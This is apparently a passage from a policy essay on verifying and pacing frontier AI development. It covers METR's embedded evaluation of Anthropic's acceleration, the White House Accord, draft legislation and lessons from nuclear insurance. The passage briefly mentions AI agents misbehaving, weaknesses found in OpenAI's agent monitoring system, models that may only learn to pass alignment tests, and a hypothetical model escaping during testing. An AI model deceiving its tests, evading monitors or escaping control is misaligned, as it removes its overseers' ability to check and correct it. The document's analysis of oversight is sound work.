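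He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, would give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

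Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei called that step the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

Admitting outside evaluators is a much smaller step for a company than slowing down, which could lose it the race if its rivals don't slow down too. A company can admit evaluators alone and still work at full speed, so this is a plausible place to start. But rivals can infer little from that choice about whether the company would also slow down.

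### The terms of entry

METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, had already reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. That review, from May, found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). Such reviews relied on documents that Anthropic chose to share. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a later report, from August, using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions.

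On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should have no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

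Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that they could use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic couldn't veto the publication of their risk analyses. But the company could require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

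METR published four pieces of work on Anthropic between October 20 and November 9, and the company's control over the text varied.

| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, October 20 | The internal risk report | Could block publication or cut any part, but cut nothing |
| Assessment of how fast research was accelerating, November 5 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Could cut non-public information, and cut most of the key evidence |
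| Review of the automated research section of the August risk report, November 5 | The private version of the risk report and other internal data | Could cut non-public information, but METR described every cut that mattered to its conclusions |
| Evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.2, November 9 | The model, through an interface for outside users, and some company information | Could review and edit METR's draft, which METR then approved |

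The assessment of how fast research was accelerating was by far the most ambitious of the four. It began on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay and two months before the new terms, so it is better evidence of what evaluators can achieve with unusually generous access than of how a permanent team would work.

### How fast was Anthropic going?

For this assessment, METR supplied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, the units of text AI companies use to price their models, and used them mostly for data analysis. Donations fund METR, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*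 (2026).

The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and measurements from training runs, and they could ask researchers what the numbers meant. They also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let them place the models Anthropic sold and those it never released on one timeline. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

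Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They reached this conclusion partly by comparing how quickly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had risen before and after October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
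|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to compare, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

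METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgment very uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

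A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treats progress as the combined result of more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. For example, if the two used to contribute equally, methods now have to improve three times as fast.

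Better methods in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to grow by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast, which would require four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the figure to about ten, because researchers who work faster use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about twelve, in informal polls, but METR treated these as very loose evidence.

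### The dispute over Anthropic's August report

Brinsa recounts that in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

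The wording mattered because two is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes the policy, a model crosses the line if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

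Cotra went further and said that Anthropic had crossed it, based on her reading of the assessment. The evidence doesn't quite settle this, because METR compared the current rate with an average over nineteen months, while the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR's assessment came out, it said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

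This is the clearest case of Anthropic changing its position soon after METR published a finding, although the timing can't prove that METR was the cause. Investors' ability to sue over false statements in an S-1 may also have mattered. As with Gujarat's factories, an honest report may have more effect when somebody else has the power to act on it. But Anthropic changed only what it said about its speed, which stayed the same.

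### Evidence that is too useful to share

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether they affected important findings. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

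Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. METR reported this explanation without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Both sides have a point, and the problem would get worse under a pacing agreement. To be sure that Anthropic was holding back, OpenAI would want to know how much computing power Anthropic was using, how well its unreleased models performed and which research methods had worked. OpenAI could also use this information to catch up with Anthropic or overtake it. If Anthropic withheld the evidence, its rivals would have to trust METR's word.

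How much labs need to trust the evaluator depends on the game. Suppose two labs are in the stag hunt from earlier, where each should hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. Lab 2 begins 40% sure that Lab 1 is keeping their agreement. An evaluator inside Lab 1 would issue a clean report 90% of the time if Lab 1 were keeping the agreement, and 10% of the time if Lab 1 were cheating. A clean report then makes Lab 2 about 86% sure, so it holds back.

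But Lab 2 might think that a cheating lab would have a 60% chance of getting a clean report, because the evaluator is friendly with Lab 1's staff or sees only what Lab 1 allows. Lab 2 would then be only 50% sure that Lab 1 was complying, which isn't enough. If the payoffs required 75% confidence, a cheating lab's chance of getting a clean report could be no higher than 20%. The redacted evidence would help Lab 2 estimate this error rate for itself.

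To get round the problem, a second evaluator chosen by the rival could examine the full evidence and publish only whether it agreed with the first. This would resemble the back-checks in Gujarat. Alternatively, a public authority could receive the evidence. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the cuts as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) he also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

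Every additional person who sees the evidence is another possible source of leaks. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator with staff inside several rival companies would hold secrets from all of them, making it an attractive target for spies.

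### Can an evaluator verify a pace?

The November assessment supports Amodei's claim that pacing depends on insiders. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, when the first Claude Mythos model appeared, with no lasting change in speed. That argument became much harder to make once METR added the unreleased models. The estimate of acceleration also rose, from about 1.7 times in one of Anthropic's earlier documents to about 1.9. Fudenberg and Koh worried about this kind of hidden progress, which people with inside access could see and outsiders couldn't.

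Evaluators can also shorten the detection lag, but METR's reports haven't been fast so far. METR published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, almost seven weeks after making them. It also said that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold by July 15, but not until sixteen weeks after that date. At twice the old speed, AI development advances as much in sixteen weeks as it used to in 32. A permanent on-site team could report sooner if it and the company agreed in advance on what to publish and how quickly.

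It is less clear what such a team should measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" pacing commitments is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. They can't easily tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests is well behaved or has only learned in training to pass them. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute.

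METR's estimates show that speed is also hard to verify. Suppose the labs had agreed to go no more than 1.5 times as fast as they did before October 2025. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is above this limit, but other reasonable analyses give estimates on both sides of it. Anthropic's rivals could have accused it of cheating and Anthropic could have denied it, both citing the same data.

A limit on something easier to count would leave less room for argument. Evaluators could check how much computing power a company used, when it first let its staff use a new model, or whether it completed a promised test before doing so. These are imperfect measures of danger, but two evaluators looking at the same records should get the same answer. In a related comment on Anthropic's new terms, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

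### Independence and authority

Four days after Amodei's essay, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company and is the wrong organisation for this job.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they evaluate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

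Money is another concern. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are the companies' main product and can be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

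METR is also small, with about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands of employees. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and METR's staff know that Anthropic can ask them to leave. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

METR's conduct answers part of this criticism. In May it said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not support its conclusion, and in November it said that another had understated how fast the company was moving. Anthropic had little to gain from either statement, and the second came just before its share sale. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its host would probably have kept quiet. METR also does not rely on one company for tokens, as it says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided them too. It raised about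 $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should let it hire more people.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. In the inspection game, METR can raise the chance that someone detects a violation, but it cannot impose a penalty. Publicity can sometimes substitute for a penalty, for instance when METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on AI incidents to the US Senate in September. But Anthropic chose METR, decides which requests to grant and can end the arrangement. Ending it would raise suspicion that Anthropic was hiding something, though less so if a more agreeable evaluator was ready to step in.

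This also affects what a rival can infer from a clean report. Even if METR is completely honest, OpenAI has to consider whether Anthropic would have let METR stay and see the relevant records if there had been cheating to find.

### A White House pledge

The US government has since asked other companies to bring in outsiders. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

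The White House announced the deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the auditors have common standards to apply.

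Each company hires its own auditor. In Gujarat, the same arrangement led to false reports when factories chose and paid their auditors. The Accord is also voluntary, so missing a deadline would embarrass a company and annoy the White House but would not by itself break the law.

The game theorist The Anh Han and his co-authors studied pledges of this kind in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). In their model, companies racing to build AI choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. Other companies or an institution punish signatories that break it, but not companies that never signed. Han and his colleagues found that this led to good outcomes for society throughout the short races they studied. Punishing all risky behaviour did not, because it also slowed companies down when the risk was low enough for speed to be worthwhile.

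The punishment is essential because, in the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, both labs will still race if they can break their pledge without penalty.

Now suppose that the pledge takes effect only if both labs sign, and that breaking it then brings an expected penalty of 3. A lab that breaks the pledge while the other keeps it gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it gets by holding back, so both keep it. Signing is also safe, because if the other lab refuses, the pledge doesn't take effect and both race, as they would have anyway.

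A pledge that binds each lab as soon as it signs is less attractive. A lab that signs alone must either hold back and get a payoff of 0 or race and incur the penalty, while its rival races freely, so each lab would prefer the other to sign first. This is a good reason for governments to bring all the companies together on one day, as the White House did.

The Accord has the common start but lacks the penalty. The companies have also promised something different. In Han and his colleagues' model, companies promise to act safely, and those that cut corners are punished. The December deadlines require safety teams and auditors, but a company can have both and still race. Even a large fine for missing the deadlines would therefore not remove the dilemma. The deadlines could help if the labs are in a stag hunt, because auditors at all the leading American companies might eventually give each company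 some confidence about the others.

### From access to legal powers

In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed writing the evaluators' role into law. He set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. He said Anthropic had begun to follow the framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise these steps over time.

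If the law required every frontier developer to admit evaluators, Anthropic could no longer avoid scrutiny by sending METR away. Its rivals would be watched too, so it wouldn't be the only company whose speed became public. Speed limits would matter even more, because they would give evaluators a rule to check. The evaluators' independence would still depend on who appointed and paid them.

Anthropic had already been circulating a more detailed proposal in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes its terms. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic then promised to rewrite that wording because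 it was "not precise enough". Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress.

A court order is a far stronger penalty than anything in the Accord, but the standard of proof would make it hard to use for pacing. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold, but METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. Those findings would have given the government no grounds to stop anything. Pacing is meant to slow development before danger is imminent, so a law that lets the government act only once danger is imminent would give evaluators little power over the race.

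### Has any rival slowed down?

There is no public evidence that any company has slowed down because of what an outside evaluator found. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but Cotra links this to the incidents in which their AI agents misbehaved. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of this training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei cites, is dated August 26, so OpenAI can't have been responding to the published findings, though it may have heard from METR privately before then.

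Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access than any other company did, and it was speeding up while METR's staff were examining it. On November 9, four days after the staff published their assessment, METR (2026) released its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 and called the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic broke no agreement by building it, because there was no agreement on speed.

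Evaluators have also worked at OpenAI, but on a different question. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to catch its own AI agents misbehaving. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Such tests can make each company safer, but they don't show its rivals how fast it is moving. METR's list of publications up to early November includes no estimate of OpenAI's speed to compare with the one for Anthropic.

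Rivals therefore know that Anthropic has sped up, while Anthropic has no comparable outside account of its rivals. In a stag hunt, this undermines trust, because news that one side is racing gives the others a reason to race too. METR could reassure anyone only if it had similar access to several companies at once and found at least one going slower than its rivals had feared.

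## Insurers: nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and AI today

METR can report that a lab is rushing, but it can't penalize the lab financially. An insurer can, by raising the price of coverage or refusing to cover the lab. An insurer can also lose its own money if it overlooks a danger, whereas Gujarat's auditors could lose clients by reporting honestly. If an insurer covers several rival labs, it can hold them all to the same conditions.

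### How a premium can charge for haste

Suppose a lab can develop its next model slowly or quickly. Working quickly brings in an extra $300 million a year but raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 5%. An accident would do $10 billion of harm to other people. The lab would be liable for all of it but has only $2 billion in assets, so it can't lose more than that.

Without insurance, the lab's expected loss from accidents is $20 million a year if it works slowly and $100 million if it works quickly. Working quickly adds $80 million in expected losses but earns the lab $300 million, so it chooses to work quickly. If the law required the lab to buy insurance for the full $10 billion, the insurer could charge either a flat premium, say $300 million, or one equal to the expected harm.

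| $ million a year | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Net gain from haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 20 | 100 | 220 |
| Flat premium | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Risk-based premium | 100 | 500 | −100 |

The risk-based premium makes the slower choice cheaper. It works like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the lab pays it before any accident and nobody has to prove a violation. The flat premium makes haste more attractive than it would be without insurance, because the lab pays the same whatever it does and no longer has its own assets at stake. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

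To set a risk-based premium, the insurer has to know how the lab is working. If the insurer wrongly believed that haste raised the risk to only 3%, it would charge a fast lab just $200 million more than a slow one, and the lab would still hurry. An insurer can therefore make cover conditional on inspections, or refuse to pay if the lab breaks the policy's terms.

A fair premium has less effect on a rich lab. A lab with more than $10 billion in assets would already expect to lose $100 million or $500 million a year in court, and the premium would only replace that expected loss with an equal cost. Trout (2025) therefore argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that fair premiums alone don't reduce the advantage of being first. If haste were worth $600 million, the lab would pay the $500 million premium and hurry anyway.

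But an insurer can still influence a rich lab that underestimates the danger. A founder who thinks haste raises the risk only to 2% expects haste to cost an extra $100 million, while the insurer charges an extra $400 million for it. The insurer can also require precautions as a condition of cover. Trout expects these requirements to set a minimum safety standard, because an insurer doesn't care which of its clients wins the race.

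### Price-Anderson and the shared bill for an accident

American nuclear power is a precedent for making an industry insure itself against catastrophe. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which encouraged private investment by capping what a plant's owner could owe the public after an accident. Owners had to buy insurance, but they and the insurers said they also needed a government backstop. Congress later phased out most of the government's share and made the owners insure each other instead.

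The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the arrangement as it stood in July 2025 in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Source of money | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | The plant's owner, through a yearly premium of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor |
| Shared pool | About $15 billion, or up to $158 million per reactor | Every owner, but only after an accident that exceeds the private cover |
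| Surcharge | Up to $7.9 million per reactor | Every owner, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two amounts |
| Public relief | No fixed amount | Taxpayers, if Congress decides that more is needed |

The shared pool gives each owner a stake in the safety of all the others. An accident at someone else's plant could cost the owner of ten reactors about $1.6 billion. But every owner would pay the same amount per reactor, so the pool doesn't reward anyone for being safer than average. Trout also criticises the government's part of the scheme for charging essentially flat fees. The private insurers, by contrast, adjust each plant's premium using an engineering rating.

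Congress created the pool in 1975, but owners set up no effective system for policing each other until a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available for that accident and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The backlash from the public and regulators hurt the whole industry much more, by cutting its profits and slowing its expansion.

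### How the utilities inspected each other

After the accident, Walter McCarthy, who ran Detroit Edison, told the heads of other nuclear utilities that each company was "a hostage of every other licensee". In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that would inspect them all. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, attribute its founding to the view McCarthy expressed.

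The utilities pay for INPO and their executives sit on its board. Its founders had considered a board of outsiders but worried that the industry wouldn't accept its authority. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its inspectors work with engineers on loan from other utilities, which provided more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. They examine each plant's equipment, procedures, staff and management. By 2010 they had done more than 1,200 of these reviews.

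INPO can't close a plant, so it relies mostly on embarrassment. At a yearly meeting, its president showed the chief executives every utility's score, by name, from best to worst. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's detailed account of how the industry changed, one executive said that everyone wanted to be a "one" and nobody wanted to look like a poor performer in front of the others.

INPO's detailed reports stayed private. INPO had originally sent them to the whole industry, but Rees found that the writers were softening their criticism because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said that this made discussions more candid.

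At Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, INPO inspectors found managers unwilling to enforce standards, and found serious problems again a year later. INPO's president wrote the company's chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but the results of the next inspection were still bad. INPO then formed a panel from across the industry, which harshly criticised the company's leaders. The company's board pushed them into early retirement, and their successors made the changes INPO wanted. Trout, also drawing on Rees, describes what appears to be the same case and says that INPO leaked damaging information to the NRC. If so, INPO succeeded partly because a government agency could shut the plant.

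Insurance gave INPO another source of pressure on plant owners. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure the cost of cleaning up their own sites. The minimum cover is now $1.06 billion. Only one insurer provides it, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities it insures. NEIL's staff read INPO's inspection reports at INPO's office and look for anything that might make a plant uninsurable.

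Trout reports, citing Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), that NEIL insures only members of INPO and uses the inspections to set its premiums. A utility that INPO expelled would therefore struggle to buy the insurance the NRC requires. INPO said in 2007 that it had never had to suspend anyone.

### How much safer did the reactors become?

INPO's own figures show a large improvement between the early 1980s and 2007. The typical plant went from six automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and radiation doses and industrial accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Plants' output rose from 63% of the maximum possible to more than 91%.

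A statistical study that Taylor and Wolak cite found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after the accident, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest, as one would expect if INPO put the most pressure on the worst performers. But the system still missed problems such as the damage to the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant. INPO warned its members about the damage in 2002 and blamed it partly on a poor safety culture.

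It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from insurance. Before 1979, every plant already had liability insurance from a pool of ordinary insurance companies, now called American Nuclear Insurers, and the Three Mile Island accident still happened. Trout thinks the pool made a real effort to monitor plants, and nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without it. But he takes the history as a sign that mutuals are better than ordinary insurers at getting rivals to act together.

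Other things changed at the same time. The NRC tightened its oversight. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture back further, to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to identify faults at particular plants. Skilled operators bought or took over plants from weaker ones, cutting the number of operators from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Some state regulators also began to reward utilities financially for keeping their reactors running. Output had already been rising before INPO existed, from an average below 50% of the maximum in the early 1970s.

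Fear of another accident, and of how regulators would respond, probably mattered more than premiums. Reputation kept members in INPO, and INPO's link to NEIL made leaving more expensive.

The utilities also weren't racing. Regulators set the price of their electricity, so a company had little to gain by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worried that this was changing as more plants sold power on open markets. A nuclear plant could produce a megawatt-hour for about $15, and in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. At such prices, an owner with a safety problem had a strong reason to keep the reactor running for a few more days, a kind of temptation that AI labs face all the time.

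### Do insurers make good regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often do a regulator's job well. As Trout summarises their case, insurers have to estimate risks accurately to stay in business, and once they sell a policy, they keep whatever they save by preventing accidents. Car insurers, for example, paid for a research institute to test how well cars withstand crashes, years before the government did such tests, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

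Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that such successes are less common than they look. Insurers may underprice risk to win customers, fail to work together, or help clients avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. Some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on how not to get sued. Cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients keep damaging findings about a breach secret. Abraham and Schwarcz also object that a deductible, the part of a loss the client pays, is an absence of insurance, so insurers shouldn't get credit for its effects. Trout answers that even a small deductible can make clients much more careful.

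An insurer has more reason to prevent harm when that is cheaper than avoiding payment for it. If a lab is liable for an accident whether or not it was negligent, its lawyers have fewer grounds to contest a claim, and prevention becomes a better investment for the insurer. Trout therefore favours strict liability alongside insurance.

Competition between insurers can undo the benefit. In the example above, suppose a second insurer offers to cover the fast lab for $350 million instead of $500 million. Working fast now costs only $250 million more than working slowly, so the lab hurries again. The second insurer loses $150 million a year on average, but it has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. If it did, it would look like the better business for that decade, and its more careful competitor would lose customers.

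Catastrophes are also difficult to insure because many clients can suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a single flaw would affect them all, it may pay nothing for many years and then $1 billion in one. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve.

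Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. They have priced some rare disasters by modeling how they happen, such as by simulating hurricanes, and Trout finds that they cope reasonably well with dangers they can identify. They do badly with dangers nobody has thought of. But insurers have more reason to investigate a risk beforehand when a single claim could ruin them, because they can't wait to learn from accidents what to charge.

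### What insurers cover for AI

In 2025 most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. Brokers generally expected them to pay for the kinds of AI losses seen so far, such as a chatbot's false statements or a copyright violation, and courts tend to favour the customer when a policy is unclear. The large insurers Chubb and Munich Re had started to sell cover written for AI, as had specialist companies including Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers its insurance alongside a safety standard for AI agents. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but says it didn't fund his article, notes that these AI policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers.

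Since then, many insurers have moved to exclude AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November 2026. Two months earlier, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were adding AI exclusions faster than AI coverage. Her company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but the other reports suggest the same trend.

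An exclusion doesn't slow a race, since it returns the lab to the "no insurance" row of the table, where it hurries because it can't lose more than it owns. An insurer that refuses to cover AI under any conditions also gives no one a reason to become safer.

### Mandatory cover and a state backstop

Trout proposes that the law should require the leading AI developers to carry insurance, but only against catastrophes. He would encourage them to form one mutual, as the nuclear utilities did, and would bar any company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. The mutual's members would elect its board, so rivals would have some say over each other's conduct. They could also pay for safety research together, which no company wants to fund alone if its competitors will benefit. With a single insurer, developers could not shop around for a less demanding one.

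A mutual controlled by the labs might set its standards too low, especially if they all wanted to go faster. Each of NEIL's members loses if another is careless, and gains little when another falls behind. AI labs also share a reputation, and Trout warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could devastate the whole industry. But a lab that expects to win the race may care less about what happens to the industry afterwards.

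Another problem is that losses from AI could be far larger than insurers can pay. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts and defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of risk, and at about 17% for competition between developers or states. These are opinions, not measured frequencies, but a loss of $100 billion would be about five times the most cover Trout thinks a company can buy.

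If an accident would do $100 billion of harm and insurance covers at most $20 billion, the premium reflects only a fifth of the expected harm. With the same annual risks as before, 1% for a slow lab and 5% for a fast one, the fast lab would pay $800 million a year more in premiums, but its speed would add $4 billion a year in expected harm.

In earlier work, Trout proposed that governments cover disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers a premium based on risk. For disasters that would leave nobody to compensate, the premium would in effect be a tax on risk, and the money could pay for safety work. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also looks to layered schemes like Price-Anderson, but expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", which is harder to define than a radiation leak.

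A backstop that costs every lab the same would repeat the mistake of the flat premium and could encourage labs to race. Some supporters of a backstop want insurance to speed up the use of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a market in which insurance is "an accelerator, not a brake". Businesses that can insure themselves against a chatbot's mistakes will buy more chatbots, which gives the labs more money to spend on the next model.

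### Frontier training and rival states

The AI insurance on sale today pays for mistakes that products make after customers start using them, so it has little bearing on the training of frontier models. One of Trout's examples of an uninsured catastrophe is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. A catastrophe policy could cover that, and its premium could depend on how fast the lab was training new models or whether it had finished its safety tests. The insurer would then need inspectors with access like METR's.

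Even so, the premium might be too small to change a lab's pace. Trout doubts that the leaders of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI would behave very differently even if the companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. He expects insurance to affect labs' precautions more than their desire to win. No insurer has yet tested this on a frontier lab.

Insurance can do even less to slow a race between states. A government doesn't need an insurer's permission to train a model, few courts could make it pay for the damage, and standard policies exclude warlike acts. Washington could require American labs to buy catastrophe cover, but unless Beijing required the same of Chinese labs, only the American labs' costs would rise.

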